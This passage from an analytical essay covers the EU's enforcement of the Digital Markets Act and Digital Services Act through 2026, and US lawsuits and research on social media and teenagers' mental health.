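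By April 2026 the Commission had designated 23 services belonging to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Apple challenged the designation of its App Store and the iPhone's operating system in court and lost in July 2026 (Digital Journal, *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules*, 2026). That December the Commission added its first cloud computing services, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*).

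### What gatekeepers must do

| Duty | Example |
|---|---|
| No self-preferencing | Google may not give its own hotel search a better position than a similar service from another company |
| No anti-steering rules | An app store must let a music app tell users that a subscription is cheaper on its website |
| No combining personal data without consent | Meta must ask before using someone's activity on Instagram to choose their advertisements on Facebook |
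| Interoperability | Apple must let other companies' headphones use iPhone features that its own headphones use, and WhatsApp must exchange messages with other services that ask |
| Free choice of defaults and apps | iPhone owners must be able to choose a browser from a list, delete most preinstalled apps and install apps from other stores |
| No competing with businesses by using their private data | Amazon may not use a seller's unpublished sales figures to decide which products to copy |

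Each gatekeeper has to publish a yearly report on how it complies, and presents it at a public workshop where developers and competitors can ask questions. Stiehle and colleagues examined about 650 pages of these reports from five companies. The Commission then discusses any problems with the company and can issue a decision specifying what the company must do.

The Commission can fine a gatekeeper that breaks the rules up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 20% for repeating a breach. After three breaches in eight years, it can impose a structural remedy such as the sale of a business. Alphabet's revenue was $350 billion in 2024, so a 10% fine would be $35 billion.

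### How the steering rule changed Apple's terms

Spotify complained about Apple's anti-steering rule in 2019. The Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion under ordinary competition law on 4 March 2024, three days before Apple had to comply with the Digital Markets Act, but the decision covered only music apps.

The Act covers all apps. An app store must let developers tell customers "free of charge" about offers elsewhere and complete the sale there. The Commission accepts that the store can charge for introducing a new customer to the developer, but not for letting the developer direct customers elsewhere.

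Apple published its first plan in January 2024. Developers could link to their own websites but could not show the websites' prices in the app, and Apple charged a commission on purchases customers made within seven days of following the link. Its new terms also included a 50-cent fee for each yearly install above the first million. Under the original plan, an app with 3 million installs and €2 million in sales would have owed €1 million for installs alone. Apple later gave small developers a three-year exemption.

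In June 2024 the Commission told Apple that its terms appeared to break the Act. Apple then allowed developers to show prices, but introduced two new fees. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and gave it 60 days to comply. Apple responded with another set of fees, which could still reach 20% of a sale. The Commission was still assessing Apple's revised terms a year after the fine.

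In August 2026 Apple announced a single set of terms for all developers in the EU, starting on 1 October. Apple (2026) said the changes resolved its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative distribution. Apple dropped the fee per install, according to *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also cut its standard commission from 30% to 26%, and said most developers could pay less (*Apple introduces App Store changes*, The Irish Times, 2026).

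A developer paying the standard rate on €100,000 of sales would save €4,000. That saving is worthwhile, but it came more than two and a half years after Apple's first plan. Each time the Commission objected to a fee, Apple could design another and collect it while officials studied it.

### Fines for Meta and Google

On the day it fined Apple, the Commission also fined Meta €200 million for making Europeans either accept personalised advertising or pay. The Act requires a gatekeeper to offer an equivalent service to people who refuse to let it combine their data, and the Commission ruled that a paid subscription did not meet this requirement. In January 2026 Meta began letting users choose, at no charge, between fully personalised advertisements and less personalised ones based on less data. Apple, whose fine equalled about half a day's revenue, and Meta both appealed.

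On 23 July 2026, the European Commission fined Google €890 million, Google's first fines under the Digital Markets Act. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), €460 million was for self-preferencing in search, where Google placed its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominently than similar services. The other €430 million was for anti-steering rules in its app store, Google Play, where Google restricted how developers could promote outside offers and charged them too much for too long after they gained a customer. The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply, and said the company had already made substantial progress by starting to test changes to its search results.

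The EU announced its fines against Google a day before the White House was expected to impose new tariffs, according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026). The fines brought Google's total EU competition penalties to €10.38 billion, according to Security Affairs' *Google Fined €890M Under EU Digital Markets Act*.

The Act sped up enforcement. The Commission took two years and four months to investigate Google's search results under the Act, compared with more than six and a half years in the Shopping case. But Google had again favoured its own shopping results, among other services, nine years after the Commission first ordered it to stop. The new fines were about 0.3% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue, so they probably gave Google less reason to change than the threat of a larger penalty later.

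The Commission has sometimes achieved more without a fine. It closed a case about how Apple lets users choose a browser after Apple changed the design. In March 2025 it specified nine iPhone features that Apple must open to other companies' devices, such as smartwatches and headphones. Apple appealed, but by December it had made several of the features available, including easier pairing and better notifications. The US Justice Department is still waiting for a trial on a similar complaint.

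### What changed for users and developers

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which contains much of the evidence on the Act's effects, reports large gains for small browsers after Apple and Google introduced choice screens. Aloha's new users rose by 250%, and Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. These figures come from the browser companies, and the gains started from a small base. A browser that grows from 1% to 2% of iPhone users has doubled, but Safari has lost very little. The American experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues also suggests a small effect, since few people moved to Bing when they were forced to choose a search engine.

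Several other app stores have opened on iPhones in the EU, where Apple's store used to be the only one. Epic reported that 65% of people who tried to install its store gave up partway through. After Apple shortened the process in July 2025, only 25% did. Apple made the change three months after the Commission objected to its terms for rival stores, so the drop is good evidence that enforcement helped. It is much harder to find out how many people use these stores regularly. One of them, Setapp Mobile, closed in February 2026, and its owner blamed Apple's complex and changing terms.

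Lower fees have not clearly led to lower prices. A 2025 study funded by Apple found that developers who moved to terms with lower commissions kept or raised the prices of about nine in ten products. Apple has an interest in this result, and prices may take longer to fall than the few months the study covered. But a developer with no close competitor has little reason to pass on its savings, so the steering rule may help app makers much more than their customers.

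The rule on combining data has had a larger effect on users' behaviour. The European Commission reports that more than 45% of users of some gatekeepers refuse to let the company combine their data, and that up to 90% refuse on some consent screens. As with Apple's tracking prompt, many people refuse once a company has to ask them clearly. But Instagram can still record what they do on Instagram if they refuse.

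Few companies or users have taken up some of the Act's other opportunities:

- Google offers rival search engines data about searches and clicks, but the Commission found no meaningful uptake. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google should share the data.
- Only two messaging services, BirdyChat and Haiket, had connected to WhatsApp by April 2026. Both are start-ups.
- Apple received 102 requests to open iPhone features between May and December 2025. Its 2026 compliance report listed solutions for 22 requests, while Google had released none in response to the requests it received.
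- Thousands of people have used the new tools for moving their data from one service to another, a tiny share of the hundreds of millions who could.

Unsurprisingly, few people transfer their data, since most have nowhere useful to move it. *Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik et al., 2025) argues that European rules still mainly serve the companies that handle data, and that people should be able to gather their data in a secure space of their own. A co-founder of Prifina, which develops this kind of technology, co-wrote the article.

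### The dispute over hotel bookings

When someone searches for a hotel in Lisbon, Google can show its own map and prices, links to booking sites, or links to the hotels themselves. To comply with the ban on self-preferencing, Google removed some links to its own services and gave more space to comparison and booking sites. In 2024 it claimed that these changes had reduced free clicks to hotels' own booking pages by up to 30%.

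Many hotels agree that they have lost business. The European Commission reports that small hospitality businesses described declines of 20% to 30% in web traffic or direct sales. One trade association claimed that some retailers had lost 40% to 50% of their unpaid traffic.

Rival search services dispute Google's explanation and told the Commission that Google had made its results page confusing and was deliberately delaying compliance. The Commission has not endorsed Google's design and thinks Google could obey the rule while keeping the page easy to use. Everyone supplying evidence has something to gain, since Google benefits if the ban appears to hurt small businesses and booking sites benefit from the traffic that hotels lose.

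Even if Google's figure is right, a 30% fall in direct clicks does not mean 30% fewer bookings. Suppose a hotel sells 100 nights at €100 each, half of them through its own website. If 15 of those 50 direct bookings move to a booking site that charges a 15% commission, the hotel loses €225, or about 2% of its sales. The loss is larger if some guests choose a different hotel on the booking site.

Part of that money goes to Booking, which is a gatekeeper too. The ban on self-preferencing may therefore have weakened Google's power over hotels while strengthening Booking's. Hotels can respond by offering lower prices on their own websites, which the Act no longer allows Booking to forbid. The hotel in the example could charge €90 for a direct booking and still earn more than the €85 it receives through the booking site.

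### The official review

The European Commission published its first review of the Digital Markets Act on 28 April 2026. It concluded that the Act was "fit for purpose" and did not need revision, although it had not reached its full potential. The Commission planned to pay more attention to AI and cloud computing, and decided that it was too early to require social networks to exchange posts and messages with one another.

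In *The EU’s Marking of Its Own Digital Markets Act Homework Found Wanting*, Howell (2026) criticises the Commission for reviewing its own law. Brussels Signal's *Tech industry rejects EC’s ‘unbalanced’ evaluation on Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that technology companies complained the review was unbalanced and ignored harm to consumers and businesses. Apple, for example, has delayed some features in the EU because of the Act, including one that lets people use their iPhone from a Mac.

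Digital rights campaigners think the Commission has been too gentle. EDRi's *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026) blames weak enforcement and political interference for the gatekeepers' continued dominance.

The review is a useful record of what companies changed but a weak measure of whether markets became more competitive. Most of the duties had applied for only two years, and much of the evidence came from gatekeepers or from companies that wanted stricter enforcement. The cases on Apple's fees and Google's search results support EDRi's complaint about enforcement, because both companies still had terms the Commission considered illegal more than a year after it first objected.

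### Market-making or social protection

In *Counter-Hegemonic Neoliberalism*, Staab, Sieron and Piétron (2022) doubt that European platform laws break with free-market thinking. They argue that a company like Amazon owns a market rather than just holding a strong position in one. It collects the data on what sells, decides who may trade, influences prices and sets standards for sellers. In the European tradition, governments set a market's basic rules and companies compete within them. Staab and colleagues read the Digital Markets Act as an attempt to take that role back from the platforms.

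The EU could have responded in other ways, such as funding a public search engine or app store. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that the EU has increased public investment in technology, but its platform laws mainly try to restore competition. They call this approach "counter-hegemonic neoliberalism" because it challenges the most powerful companies while relying on markets to organise digital life.

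Polanyi would probably have agreed that the Digital Markets Act is mainly a way of making markets work. He wrote that antitrust laws came from supporters of free markets, who turned to regulation when companies used their freedom to restrict competition. The Ten Hours Bill protected workers however many mills competed for them, whereas many of the Act's duties help people only if a competitor offers them something better.

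This matters less when a platform harms people who sell through it. App developers who pay a lower commission, and hotels that can charge less on their own websites than on Booking, have gained some protection from companies they cannot easily leave. The rule on combining data also protects users directly, even if they have no other service to go to.

In practice, the Act has also worked less like a market-making law than Staab and colleagues expected. Few iPhone owners have moved to other app stores, and Apple set its commission after two years of argument with the European Commission rather than in response to competition, much as a water company might agree its prices with a regulator. Such supervision can protect businesses even if no serious competitor appears, but only while officials keep up the pressure.

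Competition and lower fees would do little about some other harms that people associate with platforms. For example, a new video app could take half of TikTok's users by being even harder to stop using. The Commission left such harms to the Digital Services Act, which it proposed on the same day as the Digital Markets Act.

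## Europe's rules for online content, 2020 to 2026

The Digital Services Act deals with illegal and harmful material on platforms, from false accusations to dangerous toys. A government could try to reduce such material by ordering platforms to delete it. Germany tried something close to this in 2017, with a law that let it fine social networks up to €50 million if they repeatedly failed to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Critics expected companies to delete anything doubtful, because the law punished them for leaving up illegal posts but not for removing legal ones.

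The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how platforms make decisions about users' content. The Act leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws and bans any general duty to monitor what users post, according to the Commission's answers in Kurzy.cz's *Digital Services Act (Questions and Answers)*. It also keeps an older EU rule that a platform is not liable for a user's illegal post until it knows about it. The Act became law in October 2022. The largest services had to comply from August 2023, and smaller ones from February 2024.

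### What platforms must do

Suppose a diner falsely writes on a review site that a restaurant has rats. The site must give the restaurant an easy way to report the review as illegal, and then decide what to do. If it removes the review, it must tell the diner why, and whether it relied on a law or on its own rules. The diner can appeal to the site for free, then to a court or to an independent dispute body whose decisions are not binding. The restaurant can also appeal if the site leaves the review up. All but the smallest platforms must send their reasons for each removal to a public database.

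Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, have further duties. Every year they must assess and reduce their systemic risks, meaning society-wide harms arising from a service's design or use. The risks named in the law include illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public health and children (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These services must also pay for an independent audit, give researchers access to data, publish a database of their advertisements and offer a feed not based on a profile of the user.

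The Commission supervises the largest services and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. It can also accept binding commitments from a company instead of fining it. Blocking a platform is much harder, because essentially the platform must have refused to remove illegal content and a court must be involved.

The Commission designated 17 platforms and two search engines in April 2023 (Lacourt, *DSA*, 2023). By November 2026 its list had grown to 28 services, including Reddit, the games platform Roblox, and ChatGPT as a search engine, all added that August.

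### Dangerous products on Temu

The Commission's case against Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, is the first to go from a company's own assessment of a systemic risk to a fine and a plan to correct the problem. European consumer groups complained about Temu in May 2024, the same month the Commission designated it. Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that the groups' later tests found toys containing chemicals linked to reproductive harm at up to 240 times the legal limit.

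Temu itself first had to assess the risk of illegal goods being sold on its site. In its 2024 assessment, it relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence from the site. It also did not properly examine whether its recommendations, or the influencers it pays to promote products, could spread them further.

The next safeguard is an audit by an outside firm, which the platform chooses and pays. The auditor checks whether the platform has met each of its obligations. If the auditor finds a problem, the platform must explain how it will respond. But the Commission makes its own judgement, so a favourable audit does not protect a platform from a fine.

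The European Commission opened proceedings against Temu in October 2024 and hired a testing organisation to buy products from it anonymously. A "very high percentage" of the selected phone chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained dangerous chemicals or parts that a child could choke on. The Commission concluded that Temu had seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal products (*Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million, about 0.4% of the 2024 revenue of Temu's parent company, PDD Holdings. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said that the decision concerned its first assessment, not its current systems.

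In October the Commission accepted Temu's plan to fix the problem. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu will carry out a risk analysis specific to its platform, examine the limits of its content moderation and measure whether its safeguards work. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment, so regulators will receive it almost three years after the consumer groups complained. Three other parts of the case, including one on addictive design, were still open when the Commission imposed the fine.

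### Enforcement so far

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. Twitter's blue tick once meant that the company had checked who owned a prominent account, but after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it began selling ticks to subscribers. The Commission found that this deceived users and exposed them to impersonation scams (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). It also found that X's advertising database was unreliable and that X obstructed researchers who wanted public data. X had 60 working days to propose a solution for the ticks and 90 for the other breaches (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission accepted its plan in July 2026.

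The table shows how long the main cases took from the opening of proceedings. It is based largely on the European Commission's list of its enforcement actions.

| Company and subject | Opened | Latest result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, rewards for watching videos | April 2024 | Binding commitments, August 2024 | 3 months |
| AliExpress, advertising and other duties | March 2024 | Binding commitments, June 2025 | 15 months |
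| Temu, assessment of illegal products | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 months |
| TikTok, advertising database | February 2024 | Binding commitments, December 2025 | 21 months |
| X, blue ticks and transparency | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 23 months |
| AliExpress, illegal products | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Meta, reporting and appeals | April 2024 | Binding commitments, November 2026 | 31 months |
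| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | 31 months so far |
| TikTok, "rabbit hole effect" of its feed | February 2024 | Preliminary findings, November 2026 | 32 months so far |

The quickest case concerned TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. The Commission threatened to suspend the rewards in the EU while it investigated, and TikTok suspended them itself two days later. It had only just introduced them in France and Spain, so it had little to lose. The slowest cases concern features much more important to the companies, such as TikTok's main feed and Meta's advertising.

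Preliminary findings are formal accusations, and the company can reply before the Commission decides. The Commission issued several more against TikTok and Meta in 2026, and against three pornography sites in March. It also began investigating X's AI chatbot, Grok, in January, and opened proceedings against Shein in February, Snapchat in March and Booking.com in October. YouTube has about 417 million EU users, more than any other designated service, but had received only requests for information by early November.

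Courts have mostly supported the Commission. Peers reports that Zalando and Amazon lost challenges to their designation and have appealed, and that the General Court rejected a similar case from the pornography site Stripchat in October 2026. Amazon briefly won permission to delay publishing information about its advertisers, but a higher court reversed that ruling, so Amazon has had to comply while it litigates. Meta and TikTok won a narrower case in September 2025, when the General Court ruled that the Commission had used the wrong procedure to set the annual fee it charges them for supervision.

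No court has yet ruled on a fine under the Act. X, its parent company X.AI Holdings and Musk each filed a case in February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. AliExpress also plans to appeal, according to *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026).

### Checking what companies report

Under the Act, platforms disclose a large amount of data about decisions they used to make in private. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, tested whether Instagram's data were consistent. They compared its first four transparency reports with the public database of individual decisions, which contained more than 58 million Instagram entries for the periods studied. They also checked whether the totals in each report added up and whether the figures made sense from one report to the next.

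The number of accounts Instagram closed should be roughly the same in both sources, but it was not.

| Instagram report | Closures in the report | Closures in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 15.4 million | 9.0 million |
| Third | 18.0 million | 12.6 million |
| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million |

These gaps do not prove that Instagram hid anything. Its reports count account "terminations", while the database also uses the broader term "restrictions", and some decisions may enter the database late. But a regulator checking how many accounts Instagram closed between April and September 2024, the period of the third report, could get two figures that differ by more than 5 million.

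Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Between the second and third reports, the number of posts and other items that Instagram removed fell from 37 million to 12 million. Almost all of the drop was in spam. The reports do not explain whether there was less spam, Instagram became worse at finding it, or the company changed how it counted. Companies also measure mistakes differently, so Instagram's "automation overturn rate" of 8.4% and TikTok's "error rate" of 1.4% do not show which company makes fewer.

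Some of these problems may already be smaller. The share of Instagram's removals that fell into none of the listed categories dropped from 94% in its first report to 2% in its fourth. Standard reporting templates also became compulsory in July 2025, after the periods Sekwenz and colleagues studied. Instagram is only one service, but research on others has found similar faults. Amaury Trujillo and colleagues examined 195 million database entries from the eight largest social media platforms and found many inconsistencies, particularly in X's data.

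The systemic-risk reports are harder to check than the removal figures. Sekwenz and colleagues found that Instagram described measures such as fact-checking and user education without measuring what they achieved. Instagram listed election interference as a risk, but neither the database nor its transparency reports had a matching category, so outsiders could not use them to find out how much election-related material it had removed.

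KPMG (2026) compared published audits and found that the share of positive opinions rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, while the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Platforms may have improved, or they may have learned what auditors wanted to see. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in the system looking useful.

Independent researchers could provide a better check, but they need the platforms' data. The Act entitles them to public data, and since October 2025 approved researchers have also been able to apply for internal data to study systemic risks. That month the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data so burdensome that researchers often received incomplete or unreliable information. It had not made a final decision in either case by early November 2026. X's fine shows that obstructing researchers can be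 expensive, but a study of an election is much less useful if the data arrive two years after the vote.

### The censorship objection

X's supporters call the Digital Services Act a censorship law. ADF International, which is helping X with its appeal, uses that description throughout *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026). American officials such as Secretary of State Marco Rubio have accused Europe of attacking American companies, and the US government has retaliated with visa bans.

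The best argument for this view is that platforms might remove lawful posts even without an order from the Commission. The Act requires platforms to reduce risks to "civic discourse", a phrase that people with different politics will interpret differently. A company that could lose 6% of its turnover might remove too much to be safe, and the public would see only the company's decision. Officials can also apply pressure informally. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Act, published a letter warning Musk about harmful content just before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. The Commission said that Breton had not cleared the letter with his colleagues.

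The Commission's defenders can point out that it did not punish a platform for leaving up a political opinion in any of the three cases. The X decision concerned ticks, advertisements and data, and the two larger fines concerned illegal products on Chinese marketplaces. When a platform removes someone's post, the Act also gives that person a right to reasons and an appeal, which many users previously lacked.

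In the six months to September 2024, Instagram received about 322,000 reports of illegal content in the EU and removed about 76,000 items in response, so it did not simply delete whatever people reported. It removed 12 million items under its own policies over the same period, which means that most moderation consisted of a private company applying its own rules. The Act also did not prevent Meta from loosening its rules on hateful posts in January 2025. But the figures don't show how far fear of the Commission influenced the company's rules, and Instagram probably received fewer reports because it made them difficult to submit.

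The fines so far therefore give little support to the charge of censorship, but the concern about informal pressure is reasonable. The Commission is a political body as well as a regulator, and no court has yet decided how far it can go in judging how a platform treats lawful speech.

Britain faced the same problem with its Online Safety Act of 2023. An early version of the bill would have required the largest platforms to address material that was legal but harmful to adults, but the government dropped this requirement in 2022 after objections about free speech. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of specific safety measures, and a company that follows them counts as having met the corresponding duties. This gives companies more certainty than the EU's open-ended duty to reduce systemic risks, and so less reason to remove lawful posts just in case. But a company can follow the codes while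 a risk they do not cover grows. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, and Ofcom can fine companies that breach their duties up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

### The paperwork objection

Other critics think the Act changes too little. Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford, has warned that such rules encourage platforms to treat moderation as a compliance exercise, as banks do with financial regulation, and to focus on what auditors can count. A company can then hire more lawyers and publish longer reports without changing what its users see.

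A typical scam advertisement on Meta's platforms uses a fake video of a celebrity to promote an investment, then sends people to a website that takes their payment details. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that such advertisements had appeared billions of times in the EU. Meta had identified the problem in its own risk reports, but it remained largely unchanged through four annual assessments. Meta had a financial reason to move slowly. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the company had internally estimated that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods worldwide. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad.

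The Commission replies that the paperwork makes enforcement possible. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner now responsible for the Act, said of the Temu case that risk assessments "are not box-ticking exercises". A written assessment commits a company to a claim about its service, which the Commission can then test, for example by buying chargers sold there. If Meta reports the same risk every year, it cannot easily say that it did not know about it. The maximum fine, 6% of annual revenue, would be about $10 billion based on Meta's 2024 revenue.

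This reply is persuasive only if the Commission follows up quickly and demands more than better reports. Much of Temu's plan is further analysis, because its offence was a poor assessment. In the AliExpress decision, the Commission also penalised the company for failing to take effective measures against illegal products. CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros* describes how AliExpress had overestimated its system for detecting them and had not properly checked whether it employed enough reviewers. It will take another round of test purchases to establish whether shoppers now receive fewer dangerous products from either site.

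Users will notice the changes to Meta's reporting tools more directly. Reporting an illegal post on Facebook or Instagram took 11 to 20 clicks. Meta has promised to make the form available within two clicks and to remove messages suggesting that people first consult a lawyer, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). People who appeal against a removal will be able to explain why and attach evidence. Meta has until the end of March 2027 to make these changes, almost three years after the Commission opened the case. Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026) calls the changes superficial and points out that they do not solve the problem of wrongly suspended accounts.

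## Child safety and social media, 2021 to 2026

By the summer of 2021, worries about privacy and competition had led to many hearings in Congress but no major federal law. That September the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied before she left Facebook. The documents about teenagers on Instagram caused the most anger. A slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

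### What Facebook's researchers had measured

Facebook's researchers surveyed and interviewed teenagers about how Instagram made them feel. Of the girls who said they had felt bad about their bodies, 32% said Instagram made them feel worse. The slide reporting this figure did not state that it covered only these girls, so it appeared to describe a third of all girls. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

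Facebook replied that some of the research had involved only 40 teenagers. It also said that its researchers had asked about 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety. For every problem except body image, girls who had it were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt.

Neither set of answers can show what effect Instagram had. The researchers asked teenagers to judge the causes of their own feelings, and did not compare them with similar teenagers who did not use the app. A girl who feels worse after looking at Instagram might have felt just as bad after reading a fashion magazine. The surveys could also miss harm, because a boy who sleeps badly after scrolling until 2 a.m. may not blame his phone.

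The documents were better evidence about Facebook's honesty. In March 2021, when a member of Congress asked about children's mental health, Mark Zuckerberg said that using social apps to connect with people could have benefits, but he did not mention his own researchers' concerns. Within two weeks of the *Journal*'s first article about Instagram, Facebook paused its plan for a version of the app for children under 13.

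### Why child safety united the critics

Parents could see when a 13-year-old would not put down her phone, whereas few people notice when a company misuses their data, and fewer still feel harmed by an exclusive contract for a search engine. Some parents had lost children to suicide or to drugs bought through social media, and they brought photographs of them to congressional hearings. At a hearing in January 2024, Zuckerberg stood up, turned to these families and apologised.

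The backlash over child safety fits Culpepper and Thelen's view that consumers turn against a company when its interests conflict with their own. A parent who wants a child to sleep is in direct conflict with a company whose app sends notifications at midnight. The companies' usual defence, that people choose to use their services, is also weaker for children, whom the law already bars from gambling or buying alcohol.

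Republicans and Democrats had argued for years about which posts platforms should remove, but they could support limits on late-night notifications without settling that argument. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care that their design did not harm minors. The House did not vote on it before the session ended, partly because some Republican leaders worried about free speech.

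State attorneys general and school districts could sue under existing laws without waiting for Congress. Seattle's public schools sued in January 2023, arguing that platforms had caused mental health problems that the schools had to spend money on. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, credits the later settlement with Meta to years of pressure from advocates, families and attorneys general.

### The scientific dispute

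The mental health of American teenagers has deteriorated. In New Mexico, persistent sadness or hopelessness among high school students was 16% higher in 2023 than in 2013, and major depressive episodes among young people more than doubled over roughly the same period, according to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court. Smartphone and social media use spread during these years, but researchers disagree about how much of the change it caused.

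The strongest evidence of harm comes from 2004 to 2006, when Facebook opened to one group of American colleges after another. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students at colleges that had just gained access with students at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about a fifth as much as losing a job does. Students did not choose when their college got Facebook, so the result cannot simply reflect unhappy people spending more time online. It also includes the effect on students who stayed off Facebook and felt left out. But these students were older than most of the teenagers in the lawsuits, and Facebook did not yet have an endless feed of videos chosen by an algorithm.

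The best-known study on the other side is *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski. They ran thousands of plausible analyses on surveys of 355,358 adolescents, because a researcher who runs only one can choose it to get the expected answer. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and regularly eating potatoes had nearly as strong a link with low well-being.

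Even a percentage that small can reflect a large difference in risk. Suppose a school has 1,000 students, half of whom use social media heavily. If 60 of the heavy users and 40 of the others are depressed, heavy use explains only about 0.4% of the variation in depression, even though depression is 50% more common among heavy users. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues also objected that the study combined social media with television and games. When they analysed social media separately for girls, they found a much stronger link. But even a strong link could arise because depressed teenagers spend more time on their phones.

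Official bodies have read this evidence differently. The US Surgeon General warned in 2023 that features such as endless scrolling could encourage excessive use. That December, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine concluded that research had not shown social media to change adolescents' health across the whole population. Both could be right if social media badly affects a minority of teenagers and barely affects the rest. Meta's data suggest that such a minority exists. According to a 2022 internal presentation cited by the New Mexico court, 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use, and 7.4% used it so late at night that they were probably losing sleep.

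The research therefore supports some protection for heavy users, but it cannot establish how much social media contributed to the rise in depression. A jury does not need to answer that question to decide whether an app injured one person or whether a company lied about the risks.

### How the lawsuits avoided Section 230

To get around Section 230, lawyers sued over what the companies themselves had built and said, not over users' posts. A federal appeals court set an important precedent in May 2021 in a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was moving. Three young men had died in a car that had been travelling at more than 100 miles an hour while one of them was using the filter. The court let two of their families sue because the complaint was about Snapchat's own feature and did not depend on anybody's post.

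Claims of deception avoid the immunity even more clearly, since a company's statements about safety are its own words. Design claims are less clear-cut. An algorithm that recommends a video about extreme dieting is part of the product, but the harm also depends on the video, which somebody else made. PBS reports that New Mexico's lawyers argued Meta was responsible for its role in promoting such material.

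In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that families suing social media companies in federal court could pursue claims over weak parental controls and age checks. But she held that Section 230 barred their claims that the companies should have set default time limits or blocked the apps at night.

A month earlier, in October 2023, 33 states had jointly sued Meta in federal court, and nine other attorneys general had sued in their own courts. The joint case accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use, misleading the public about the risks and illegally collecting data from children under 13. In June 2026 Gonzalez Rogers sent the main claims to trial. She also ruled that if the federal children's privacy law applied, Meta had not met the law's requirements for notifying parents and getting their consent, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced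 limits on teen social media use* (2026).

### The trials in Los Angeles and New Mexico

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury became the first to decide whether social media had injured a particular user. It found Meta and Google negligent and awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The plaintiff, a young woman known as Kaley, said that using Instagram and YouTube compulsively from early childhood had caused her depression and anxiety. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

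Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes one juror as saying, "We wanted them to feel it." The $6 million in damages was too small to matter to either company's finances, but thousands of other people had filed similar claims. Both companies said they would appeal. Meta argued that nobody could link teenagers' mental health to a single app, and Google argued that YouTube is a streaming service rather than social media.

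A day earlier, a jury in Santa Fe had reached a verdict in a case New Mexico brought in December 2023, separate from the state's privacy suit over Cambridge Analytica. Much of the case concerned sexual exploitation. Instagram recommends accounts similar to those a user already follows, so it recommends more children's accounts to an adult who follows children. In an internal test from June 2019, 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sex, belonged to teenagers. In 2020 a Meta employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules.

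The judge told jurors to count the New Mexicans under 18 who had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks. The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. This was less than a fifth of what the state had asked for, and Meta's shares rose 5% in after-hours trading, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

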